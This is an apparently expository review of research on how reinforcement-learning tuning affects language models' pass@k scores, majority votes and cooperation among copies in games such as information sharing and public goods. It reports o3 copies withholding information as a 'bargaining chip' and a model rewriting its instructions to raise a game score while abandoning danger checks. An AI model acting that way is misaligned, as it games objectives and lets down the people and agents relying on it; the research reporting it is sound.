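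The untuned model doesn't always overtake the tuned one, even in their own data. They trained one model with six algorithms and tested each version on held-out olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. At 256 attempts, three of the six versions matched or narrowly beat the untuned model, scoring 69.2%, 69.2% and 69.7% against its 69.1%.

### Scores at successive checkpoints

A comparison of the model before and after training can't show whether the group keeps getting worse as training continues. For one GRPO run, Yue and colleagues also tested intermediate checkpoints on the held-out Omni-MATH problems:

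| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, the group's score fell by 4.4 points, or about 36 of the 821 test problems. Most of the loss came late, when the individual score was rising slowly. On the training problems, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% over those 300 steps, so little of the later improvement carried over to new problems.

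The run by Chen and colleagues is even more like the scent-following swarm, whose group score fell after its individual score had levelled off. They trained on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs (full passes through the set). The figures below are averages over two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench.

| Epochs | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
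| 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The first five epochs of tuning raised the individual score by nearly 11 points and lowered the group score by 4.5. The other fifteen raised the individual score by only 0.4 points and lowered the group score by another 4.6. This group scored highest before any tuning, unlike the swarm, whose score rose at first.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps with a different RLVR recipe, DAPO, and tested it on six benchmarks. By the end, the group score (pass@256) had fallen on five and stayed the same on the sixth. On OlympiadBench it fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. At step 30, the model could solve 13 OlympiadBench problems that it couldn't solve before training, but it could no longer solve 22 that it had been able to. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61. On two other benchmarks, the group score rose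 for a while before ending below its starting point. The checkpoint data covers only the group score, so it doesn't show how the individual score changed.

These three runs used different models, recipes and training problems, so a fluke is unlikely. But each curve appears to come from one training run, and there is little evidence from repeated runs. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) reports three seeds on Omni-MATH, all slightly below the untuned model at 256 attempts, with an average of 68.3% against 69.1%. These figures warrant caution because the averages for both pass@1 and pass@256 match Yue's results at step 150 to the decimal, although Zhou reports training for 1,000 steps with larger batches. Zhou also counts 654 lost problems in one difficulty class but only 201 overall.

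### Why training loses rare solutions

Zhou's explanation doesn't depend on those figures. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts. At least one of 256 copies will solve it 92% of the time. But in training, all eight attempts will fail 92% of the time, since 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92.

GRPO scores each attempt by comparing it with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

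When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the algorithm learns nothing from the problem. Meanwhile, it keeps adjusting the same parameters to suit easier problems, which can make the rare correct solution even rarer. Once the solution is rare enough, training never samples it and so can't reinforce it.

This resembles drift, because nothing in the individual score protects the rare solutions, but the change has a consistent direction. Chen and colleagues point out that training reinforces most strongly the correct solutions the model already samples most often, which concentrates probability on them.

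They also calculated that the group can gain little from most of the training. If one attempt in eight succeeds, at least one of 256 copies is practically certain to succeed, so further practice on that problem can't improve the group score. To test this, they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, making the wrong answers less likely. On difficult benchmarks, this raised pass@256 above that of the untuned model. Training only on problems the model already solved tended to lower it, and the drop was larger the more reliably the model solved them.

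### Does longer training bring the lost problems back?

One reply to Yue's team is that they stopped training too early. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, propose that training has two stages. At first, it reinforces good solutions that the model already samples often, and the range of problems the model can solve may shrink. Once those solutions are close to their maximum probability, their probability rises more slowly. If the model then happens to sample a better but rarer solution, training can raise that solution's probability, and the range may expand. Yao's team derived this from a simplified model in which each answer is a single token, the unit of text that a language model produces.

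The best-known test of long training is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which NVIDIA researchers introduced in 2025. It trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on mathematics, code, science and puzzles. To keep the model exploring, it penalises departures from a reference version of the model and periodically resets that reference.

Wu and colleagues tested the second ProRL model on 3,404 questions, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts at each. It solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model could solve. Several of ProRL's developers co-wrote the paper, so hostility to the method probably doesn't explain the result.

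The totals combine tasks with very different results. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, training raised success on one attempt from 12% to 96%, and both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, the trained model scored 28% on one attempt and the original model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the original model 40%. On three other puzzles, the trained model stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

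Long training also stops improving the individual score. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training a ProRL model that had levelled off after 3,000 steps. With the usual 16 attempts per problem, its mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 62.1 and stayed there, while its puzzle score rose from 61.3 to 62.1 and fell back to 61.5. With 512 attempts per problem, both scores reached about 63. Training is more likely to sample a rare solution when it makes more attempts, so the method addresses the cause Zhou describes. But the scores are for single attempts, so they don't measure whether a group of copies regained anything it had lost.

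The checkpoint data fit the first of Yao's two stages better than the second. In Chen's run, newly solvable problems appeared mainly early, while losses accumulated. A later expansion may need far more steps or a different training recipe, but continuing these runs made the group worse.

### Marking the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object to using pass@k as the measure. With hundreds of attempts, an untuned model may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and pass@k counts this as a success. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the working a model writes before its answer) are correct.

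They argue that RLVR should raise this score even though it rewards only answers. Correct working leads to correct answers more often than faulty working does, so rewarding the answers favours correct working on average.

Wen's team compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by the DAPO recipe. Checking the reasoning by hand would have taken too long, so they used an 8-billion-parameter model to grade each attempt several times and checked some of the grades themselves. The untuned model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as usual, but the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts on the stricter measure, which also requires correct reasoning. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

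The judge may sometimes accept bad working, but this would mostly help the untuned model, which produces more of it, so the trained model's lead would still be real. The judge may also reject working that is correct but terse, which could make the trained model appear to lead when it doesn't.

Yue and colleagues had also checked for lucky guesses by reading the working for the hardest problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the untuned model produced at least one sound solution for five of six such problems, and the trained model did so for four of six. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the untuned model did so for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. These samples are small and come from a smaller model, but they and the coding results are evidence that guessing is not the whole explanation. Wen's objection is strongest for competition mathematics with short numerical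 answers.

### Training on the group score

Developers can also make pass@k the reward, so that training raises the group score instead of the individual one. This gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves. A small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times as much. With k = 8, the multiplier is about 7.5 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. Under pass@1, it is 1 for both.

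*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that this reward made a model explore more varied answers, which then improved its single attempts too. The two scores therefore need not conflict.

Chen and colleagues use the same idea to decide which problems to train on. Their method estimates how much each problem could still add to pass@k and skips those that could add almost nothing. The table compares it with GRPO after 20 epochs of training from the same starting model.

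| | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Chen's method | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

This is close to the group-tuned comparison that the scent-following experiment lacks. The group score rose, so long training alone did not cause GRPO's losses. By the same comparison, GRPO also missed a possible gain. But the method also reduces the weight of correct answers, so it differs from GRPO in more than its choice of problems, and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

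Stopping early also helped. In another of Chen's recipes, training for 5 epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 73.7% to 77.4% but lowered pass@1 by 2.2 points. Choosing when to stop is easier here than with e-puck robots, because a developer can sample 256 attempts on held-out problems without building anything.

Another option is to train on written solutions instead of rewards. Wu's team tried both methods, starting from the same untuned model and using the same set of problems. On Minerva, the model trained on rewards with DAPO led with one attempt, 40.8% to 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the model trained on written solutions reached 66.9%, the untuned model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%.

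### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Recent results on standard RLVR mostly show small net losses or no clear change at large k. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) found that after GRPO training, a model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems it could solve before, and newly solved 5.4%. In *What Broke & Why*, training reduced the number of problems solved in 64 attempts from 20 to 19 out of 30. The developers canceled a longer run because of this, but a difference of one problem is not evidence of a decline.

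Rath's *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) compared GRPO with another training method on GSM8K. Neither method was consistently better at 8 or 32 attempts, but the wording of GRPO's correct solutions was 15% less varied. Copies can therefore become more alike without any visible change in pass@k. Results also varied by subject in *PRISM* (2026), where a conventionally prepared model improved at 64 attempts on mathematics after reinforcement learning but got worse on code.

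Other work has found that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from pretraining, the stage when a model learns from large amounts of text. Both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. When the model had first learned from example solutions, reinforcement learning only sharpened what it could already do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the usual limit to problems on which every attempt fails, which give the algorithm nothing to reinforce, and argues that a suitable curriculum can overcome this limit.

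The pattern may also differ for agents that use tools over many steps. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that on harder tasks the trained agent's lead grew with the number of attempts. *KARL* (2026), which trained an agent to search for information, reports that the trained agent's best of two attempts beat the starting model's best of sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to rule out a crossover, since in Yue's experiments it often appeared only after more attempts than that.

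The strongest version of Yue's conclusion, that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond what it could already do, no longer fits the evidence, because even standard training lets models solve some new problems. The narrower finding has held up better: standard RLVR on mathematics tends to lose more problems than it gains at large k, and continuing to train after pass@1 has levelled off can add to the losses. The checkpoint evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones. The losses also matter only to users who run many attempts and can check them. At four attempts or fewer, the GRPO model beat the untuned one on both benchmarks for which Chen's data show where the crossover falls.

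### Shared errors and majority votes

A group that can't check answers might take a majority vote. One correct copy is then not enough, and the result depends on how often the copies make the same mistake.

Suppose that 11 voters answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 92% of the time. To introduce correlation, suppose that with probability r all the voters give one shared answer, which is right 70% of the time, and that otherwise they answer independently. The correlation between any two voters is then r, and the majority is right with probability

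0.70r + 0.92(1 − r)

| Correlation (r) | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 85% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the majority's accuracy cannot exceed 85%, however many voters there are. Tuning can also reduce the group's accuracy while improving each voter's. If it raised each of the 11 voters from 70% to 75% but raised the correlation from 0.1 to 0.7, the majority's accuracy would fall from 90% to 81%.

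*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. If each model picked a wrong answer at random on a four-option question, they would match a third of the time. The study found that models matched more often than that, especially when they shared a developer or architecture or were individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a related measure that also counts agreement on correct answers and accounts for the probabilities each model gives to the options.

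These comparisons are between different models, so they don't show that tuning any of them made its errors more like the others'. The questions may also explain part of the pattern, because accurate models get the easy ones right, and the hard ones they miss may each have one especially tempting wrong answer.

For copies of a single model, tuning can move pass@k and the accuracy of a vote in opposite directions. Model A, from the earlier example, is right 20% of the time on every problem. If its wrong answers to a problem are usually the same, a large vote among its copies is always wrong, while a vote among copies of model B is right on half the problems. Tuning A into B would then improve the vote, although it halves pass@32. If A's wrong answers are so scattered that each is rarer than the right one, a large enough vote among its copies is always right, and the same tuning makes the vote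 worse.

Wu and colleagues found that RLVR concentrates a model's answers. They measured the entropy of the final answers across 32 responses per problem, which is zero if all 32 are the same. After ProRL training, average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% and entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. This agreement helps a vote when the most common answer is right, but it leaves fewer different answers to outvote a shared mistake. Adding models from other developers should make the errors more independent, but picking only the most accurate models tends to select ones that make the same mistakes.

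## Whether more capable language models cooperate less

Copies of a model that answer the same question separately can't help or hinder one another, but agents that work together often have to pass on information, share a burden or leave enough of a common resource for the rest. A model that solves harder problems alone may be no better at these things. Several teams have tested this by having copies of a model play a simple game. Most compared different models rather than the same model before and after tuning.

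### Ten copies that can help one another for free

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, designed a game that gives agents no reason to withhold help. Ten copies of one model act as colleagues for 20 rounds, starting with 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. In its turn, an agent can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. A public directory lists who holds each piece. Sending a piece carries no penalty, and the sender keeps it.

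The copy that submits a task earns $10,000. Sending a piece to another copy doesn't change the sender's revenue, but it helps the group. Every copy is prompted to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue.

The researchers also wrote a simple program that asks for every missing piece, answers every request and submits immediately. It needs two rounds per task, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. The program averaged 204, which serves as the ceiling. The table gives each model's output as a percentage of that ceiling, averaged over five runs.

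| Model | Copies do everything | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

### Unwilling or unable

A group might finish few tasks because its members withhold information or because they are bad at asking for it. To distinguish these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When requests were automated, the system asked for every missing piece and the copies only had to reply and submit, so low output suggests that they were withholding information. When replies were automated, every request got a truthful answer and the copies only had to ask and submit, so low output suggests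 incompetence.

By this test, Gemini-2.5-Flash cooperated but was bad at making requests. OpenAI's o3 requested well but cooperated poorly, reaching 95% of the ceiling when the system replied for it and 15% when it had to reply itself.

When requests were automated, the output of o3-mini's copies fell from 103 tasks to 35, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 79 to 38. This is odd because automation removes one way to fail, so the copies should have finished at least as many tasks as before. The automation must have changed something else. It sent requests for missing pieces to the listed holders in every round, which may have overloaded the copies with messages. When o3-mini's copies made their own requests, they answered 95% of the requests they received and submitted 95% of the tasks for which they had all the pieces. With automated requests, they answered 77% and submitted only 61%. Reluctance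 to help others can't explain the drop in submissions, because a copy earns revenue for itself when it submits a finished task.

The copies' private notes provide similar evidence. Yadav's team searched them for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage, and found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes but only 0.1% of o3-mini's. One o3 copy called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The notes apparently don't all come from the main experiment, because o3-mini averaged only 27 tasks in the runs searched. Even so, o3-mini's copies did badly in those runs while writing almost nothing about withholding information, so unwillingness is a doubtful explanation for o3-mini, though a good one for o3.

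### Protocols and bonuses

Small changes to the game made a large difference for some models. In one version, the prompt added a protocol that told each copy to ask for everything it needed, send what others asked for, and submit as soon as it could. In another, a copy earned $1,000 for every piece it sent, a tenth of the value of a task. The protocol raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 63, and the bonus raised it to 100.

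GPT-5-mini gained more from the protocol (from 79 tasks to 157) than from the bonus (to 137), although the automation test had indicated that it failed because it was unwilling to cooperate. Yadav and colleagues describe the model as limited by cooperation after the first experiment, but by competence after the second. The protocol tells copies of the model how to ask and also tells them to reply, so it could fix either problem.

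A third change hid the other copies' revenue from each copy, along with system messages and its own earlier notes. o3-mini's output rose from 103 tasks to 133. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 132 to 112, but its runs varied so much that the drop may be due to chance.

### What eight models can show about capability

Yadav's team measured capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Across the eight models, the correlation between rating and group output was 0.16 (p = 0.71). With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The study shows no reliable tendency for better models to form worse groups, but it can't rule out a strong one. The researchers would have needed about 85 models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.3.

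Comparisons between models from the same developer gave mixed results. The weaker o3-mini finished three times as many tasks as o3, but Gemini-2.5-Pro finished more than twice as many as the weaker Gemini-2.5-Flash. Each pair consists of two different models, as do the successive Claude models discussed in a later section. All eight models date from 2025.

The ranking depends somewhat on group size. Increasing the group from 10 copies to 20 doubled the maximum possible output. Actual output roughly doubled for o3 and rose by about 80% for o3-mini and Gemini-2.5-Pro, but did not rise for DeepSeek-R1.

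### Games in which helping has a cost

Yadav's game leaves out the conflict that often makes cooperation hard. In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by not contributing, but everyone does worse if nobody contributes. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a four-player version of the standard example, the public goods game. Each player either keeps its points or puts them into a pool, which is doubled and split equally among all four. For every point put in, the giver loses half a point and the other three gain one and a half points in total.

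In a single round, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, while o1, an early reasoning model, contributed in 20. Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash contributed every time, and its "thinking" version contributed twice. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, never contributed, but its conventional model, V3, contributed in only 23 trials, so a lack of explicit reasoning doesn't guarantee cooperation.

Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, but the more o1 agents a group contained, the less the group earned. Picking the highest earner from a mixed group would therefore mean picking o1, the model that made groups poorer. A breeder who picks the heaviest pig in a pen faces the same problem.

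These comparisons are between different models, but Li and Shirado also ran two tests that each used a single model. When GPT-4o worked through 15 reasoning steps before deciding, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. Switching on extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered its rate only from 99% to 93%. Neither test involved tuning, and GPT-4o's parameters stayed the same throughout. Tuning a model to reason at greater length might have a similar effect, but Li and Shirado didn't test that.

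In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) also found that reasoning models contributed less than conventional ones. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each copy had 20 tokens per round, and contributions to a shared pool were multiplied by 1.6. In every round, a copy could join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Four conventional models contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models contributed 5.4 to 12.6.

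In the one comparison within a model, by contrast, o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and 12.6 as the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to medium to high. Yet its earnings fell from 43.7 tokens per round to 41.5 and 37.0. Each copy would have earned 40 if nobody had contributed, punished or rewarded anyone. Punishment costs both sides tokens, and the copies used it more, relative to rewards, at higher effort. Whether more reasoning helped this group therefore depends on whether one measures contributions or earnings. The high-effort figures come from a single run.

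In an older result, more capable models did better. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents harvest a shared resource that can run out. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) says it used five copies of one model in each of three scenarios. Only the largest and most powerful models of the time kept the resource from running out, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. This result, too, comes from comparing different models. One suggested reason for the failures is that agents didn't foresee the long-term effects of their harvests. Better reasoning would help with that, whereas in a single-round public goods game it mainly helps agents see that they score more by keeping their points.

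### The same model before and after tuning

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of what tuning does. Developers first pretrain a base model, then train it on examples of good answers, and then on human preferences or other rewards. Liu's team tested one version from each of these three stages in seven families of small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Copies of the same version played one another for 200 rounds. The table shows how often they cooperated when they could see the last 40 rounds, averaged over the seven families and four payoff settings.

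| Game | Cooperative choice | Base | After examples | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Pay into the pool | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Shared resource | Take less | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Donation | Pay to benefit two others | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer | Pay for something all three players get | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Joint project | Join instead of taking a safe payoff | 87% | 76% | 78% |

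Tuned models cooperated less in every game, and most of the drop came with the first stage of tuning. In the public goods and donation games, where the group's earnings depend directly on how many players contribute, groups also earned less on average.

But the base models may not have been cooperating. In the donation game, they gave about half the time and hardly changed when the benefit to others fell by more than half, as would agents that choose almost at random. Tuning may have taught the models how the game works, including that giving lowers their own score. The group loses either way, but a developer couldn't avoid the loss by going back to the base model, because it is of little use as an agent.

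Less cooperation isn't always worse for the group. In the volunteer game, one volunteer is enough, and any others bear the cost without adding to the benefit. At the highest cost tested, seven eighths of the benefit, base models volunteered 70% of the time and fully tuned ones 34%. If three players chose independently at those rates, each would end up with an average of about 0.36 of the benefit at the base models' rate and 0.41 at the tuned models' rate.

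Both tuned versions have learned to follow instructions, so comparing them avoids the problem with base models. When Liu and colleagues asked for one isolated decision in the volunteer game, the fully tuned models volunteered 2.7 percentage points more often than those trained only on examples. In repeated play, they volunteered 7.3 points less often. Both differences varied widely between model families, but the shift from isolated decisions to repeated play went in this direction in all seven. A developer who tested only isolated decisions would have expected the last stage of tuning to increase volunteering in repeated play.

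Tuned models also reacted more strongly to a long record of past play. When the visible history grew from two rounds to 40, cooperation fell by about 1 point in base models, 8 points in models trained on examples and 11 points in models that had completed the final stage of training. This may be because a model that stops cooperating after a partner defects gives its partners a reason to stop too.

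These results look like a decline in cooperation, but Liu's team didn't measure how well each version did on individual benchmarks. More tuning also didn't always reduce cooperation. The team followed one family, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages, and cooperation rose again after a late stage of reinforcement learning on following instructions.

Tuning can also improve a group without visibly changing scores on benchmarks of individual skill. *You Only Align Once* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-14B fine-tuned to cooperate. Its score differed from the original model's by one question out of 1,319 on a mathematics benchmark, and both models solved 83 of 164 coding problems. Adding up to four tuned agents to a public goods game raised the untuned agents' average contribution from 58.5 to 73.4. This result comes from one model and one tuning method.

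*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* covers both kinds of comparison. In its main game, an agent can give up a reward to discover a danger hidden from its partner, then post a warning. Before any tuning for the game, both agents in each GPT-5.6 Sol pair avoided the danger every time. Both agents avoided it 78% of the time with Claude Opus 4.8, 22% with Muse Spark 1.1 and never with Claude Fable 5. But in a separate test with a scripted partner, Fable 5 helped in 98% of the decisions where helping meant giving up more than it got back, so it was not simply selfish.

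Dane Malenfant, who ran the study, then had Muse Spark repeatedly rewrite its own instructions to raise the game's score, which included team success. Success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of cases in which agents looked for the danger fell from 51% to almost zero. The most attractive option was always the dangerous one in the tuning episodes, and under the new instructions agents just took the second best. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed that pattern and to zero when he reversed it. With the original instructions, Muse Spark's success rates under the same two changes were 89% and 100%. As with the e-puck robots, tuning on a group score made the group perform worse when conditions differed from those used for tuning.

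### Choosing models by what they earn

Groups can also get worse without any change to the models, if people switch to whichever agents earn the most. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared five models without tuning them. The models played a game in which six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, all the players risk losing whatever they kept. Four of the five models paid in about the same amount whether the risk was low or high, although at low risk the group would do better on average by paying nothing.

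Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so groups of only its copies almost always missed the target. In a mixed group, the player that contributes least keeps the most. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents that copied higher earners, and this favoured Qwen3-235B. At a 90% risk of loss, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed new groups at random, the same rule favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its fair share, at moderate and high risk.

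Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies as short programs, with instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited, and tested the programs in larger groups, of up to 256. They then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and instruction of a higher-earning user. The table shows where group welfare settled, on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

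| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In the public goods game, contributions to the pool are doubled regardless of group size, so a contributor gets back half of each point in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to become entirely public-spirited by chance, and such groups earn enough for others to copy them. The result agrees with the breeding formula, in which harm to groupmates counts for more as the group grows. The average user's earnings fell along with the group's, so the result isn't a decline as defined here.

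### Better rules or better models

If a group does badly, its designer can replace the model or change the rules under which the copies work. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) compared these remedies using Meta's Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which are separate models, not stages of one. In one task, each of 16 cards gave a clue to which of 12 answers was right. Four copies of the small model each wrote out four cards, a program checked their notes against the cards and put them into a shared table, and a final call to the small model read the table and answered. This group was always right. The large model, with the same cards and number of calls but no table, was right 42% of the time.

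In another task, where several reports repeated the same mistake, small models that checked each report against the original record beat the large model by 68 points. The rules worked only when they supplied what was missing. When three copies read two cards each in the first task, the small models' accuracy was 26% because the table didn't contain enough clues. Han designed these tasks so that information would get lost or corrupted, which is where rules are most likely to help. Han found that rules lose their advantage when nobody can check the reports, when a stronger model can do the same work unaided, or when the final agent can't use the result.

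The results of Yadav's protocol fit this account. DeepSeek-R1 finished 166 tasks with the protocol, slightly more than the 161 that Gemini-2.5-Pro finished without it. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which already did most of what the protocol requires, finished only four more tasks with it.

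## Language-model agents competing for a limited resource

In the shared-resource games of the previous section, a group does well if every member takes less. Other resources, such as a shared job queue or budget, have room for some of the agents but not all. The group then does well only if its members act differently. This could be especially hard for copies of one model, which tend to make the same choice when they have the same information.

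### A bar with sixty places

The economist W. Brian Arthur made the problem famous in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), which imagines 100 people who decide each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. An evening there is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come. The 100 people don't consult one another and know only how many came in past weeks.

Any forecast that everyone shares becomes wrong when they all act on it. Suppose 35 people came to the bar last week and all 100 expect 35 again. They all go, and the bar is packed. The next week they all expect 100 and stay home, and the week after that they all expect an empty bar and go.

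Arthur simulated 100 agents and gave each several forecasting rules, drawn at random from a few dozen. One rule predicted the same attendance as last week, and another predicted the average of the last four weeks. Each agent acted on whichever of its own rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating around an average of 60 because the agents held different rules and any pattern that several of them noticed soon disappeared. Arthur left readers to work out what would happen if all the agents had the same rules.

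Agents can also avoid acting alike by choosing at random. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) gives the equilibrium for a single evening, in which each person goes with a probability equal to the number of seats divided by the number of people. At this equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. The review adds that a customer can count the seats but not the other people who might come. Even if there were 60 seats and all 100 people went with a probability of exactly 60%, more than 60 would turn up on about 46% of evenings.

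### Memory and cloning in the minority game

In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, Challet and Zhang simplified the bar problem into the minority game. An odd number of players each choose side A or side B, and those on the less crowded side score a point. The players see only which side won in recent rounds. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible recent history. If players remember three rounds, there are 2³ = 8 histories and therefore 2⁸ = 256 strategies. Each player gets a few strategies at random and uses the one that would have scored best so far.

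The group does best when the sides are nearly equal, since almost half the players then win. When Challet and Zhang lengthened the players' memory from six rounds to eight and then ten in a population of 1,001, the split became more even, so the group did better as its players became more capable.

Challet and Zhang then selected players by their individual scores, regularly replacing the worst player with a clone of the best. When they gave each clone one new random strategy, the split became more even over time. When the clones were exact, the population eventually consisted of copies of one player, and the split became so uneven that they report "tremendous waste". This result is a reason to be wary of finding the best individual and deploying copies of it. But the average player also did worse, so it isn't a decline as defined here.

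The benefit of a longer memory also has limits. In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo ran the game 32 times at each memory length, with 101 players who each had two strategies. With very short memories, the group did much worse than players who tossed coins. It did best with a memory of six rounds, when it beat the coin-tossers, and its performance gradually fell back to their level as memory grew longer.

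Players do poorly with short memories because they follow the same evidence. Suppose side A wins after a given history. Every strategy that would have chosen A gains a point, so the next time that history occurs, any player with at least one such strategy tends to use it. Each strategy has an even chance of choosing A, so about three quarters of the players have at least one that does, and A loses when they all pick it. The best memory length grew with the number of players, so the same increase in memory could help a large group without helping a small one.

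### Seven small language models

Neil Johnson, a physicist who had worked on the minority game since the 1990s, later ran a similar game with language models. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) used seven agents with small models. In each round, every agent decided whether to request one unit of a resource, and the system overloaded if requests exceeded the capacity C. Johnson tested every capacity from 1 to 6 at five levels of sophistication, with 20 seeds of 500 rounds each.

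Agents at the simplest level request the resource at random, all with the same probability. Higher levels add different language models, individual learning from results, and groups that form during play, which Johnson calls tribes. More sophisticated populations overloaded the resource more often when its capacity was below about half the population, and less often when it was above that. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to population alone determines whether sophistication helps or harms, and that a developer can know this ratio before deploying the agents.

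At a capacity of 1, the system overloaded in 92% of rounds, yet agents of one type, the followers, won 84% of the time. Requests fail during an overload, so the system could deliver the resource in at most 8% of rounds. At least 76 of the followers' 84 percentage points must therefore have come from staying away during an overload, which also counts as a win in this family of games.

The "intelligence" in the title refers to variety among the models, adaptation and grouping. No level changes a model's weights, and an agent adapts by adjusting a single number, so the experiment can't show whether tuning a model makes its copies worse at sharing. The levels also don't form a simple scale from better to worse, since Johnson reports that the tribes reduced overload when the resource was scarce.

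### How groups of agents cause overload

Johnson explains the results through variance, which measures how much the number of requests fluctuates from round to round. Suppose the agents form blocs of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on. All members of a bloc make the same choice, each bloc requests with probability p, and the blocs choose independently. Then

variance = p(1 − p) × (n₁² + n₂² + …)

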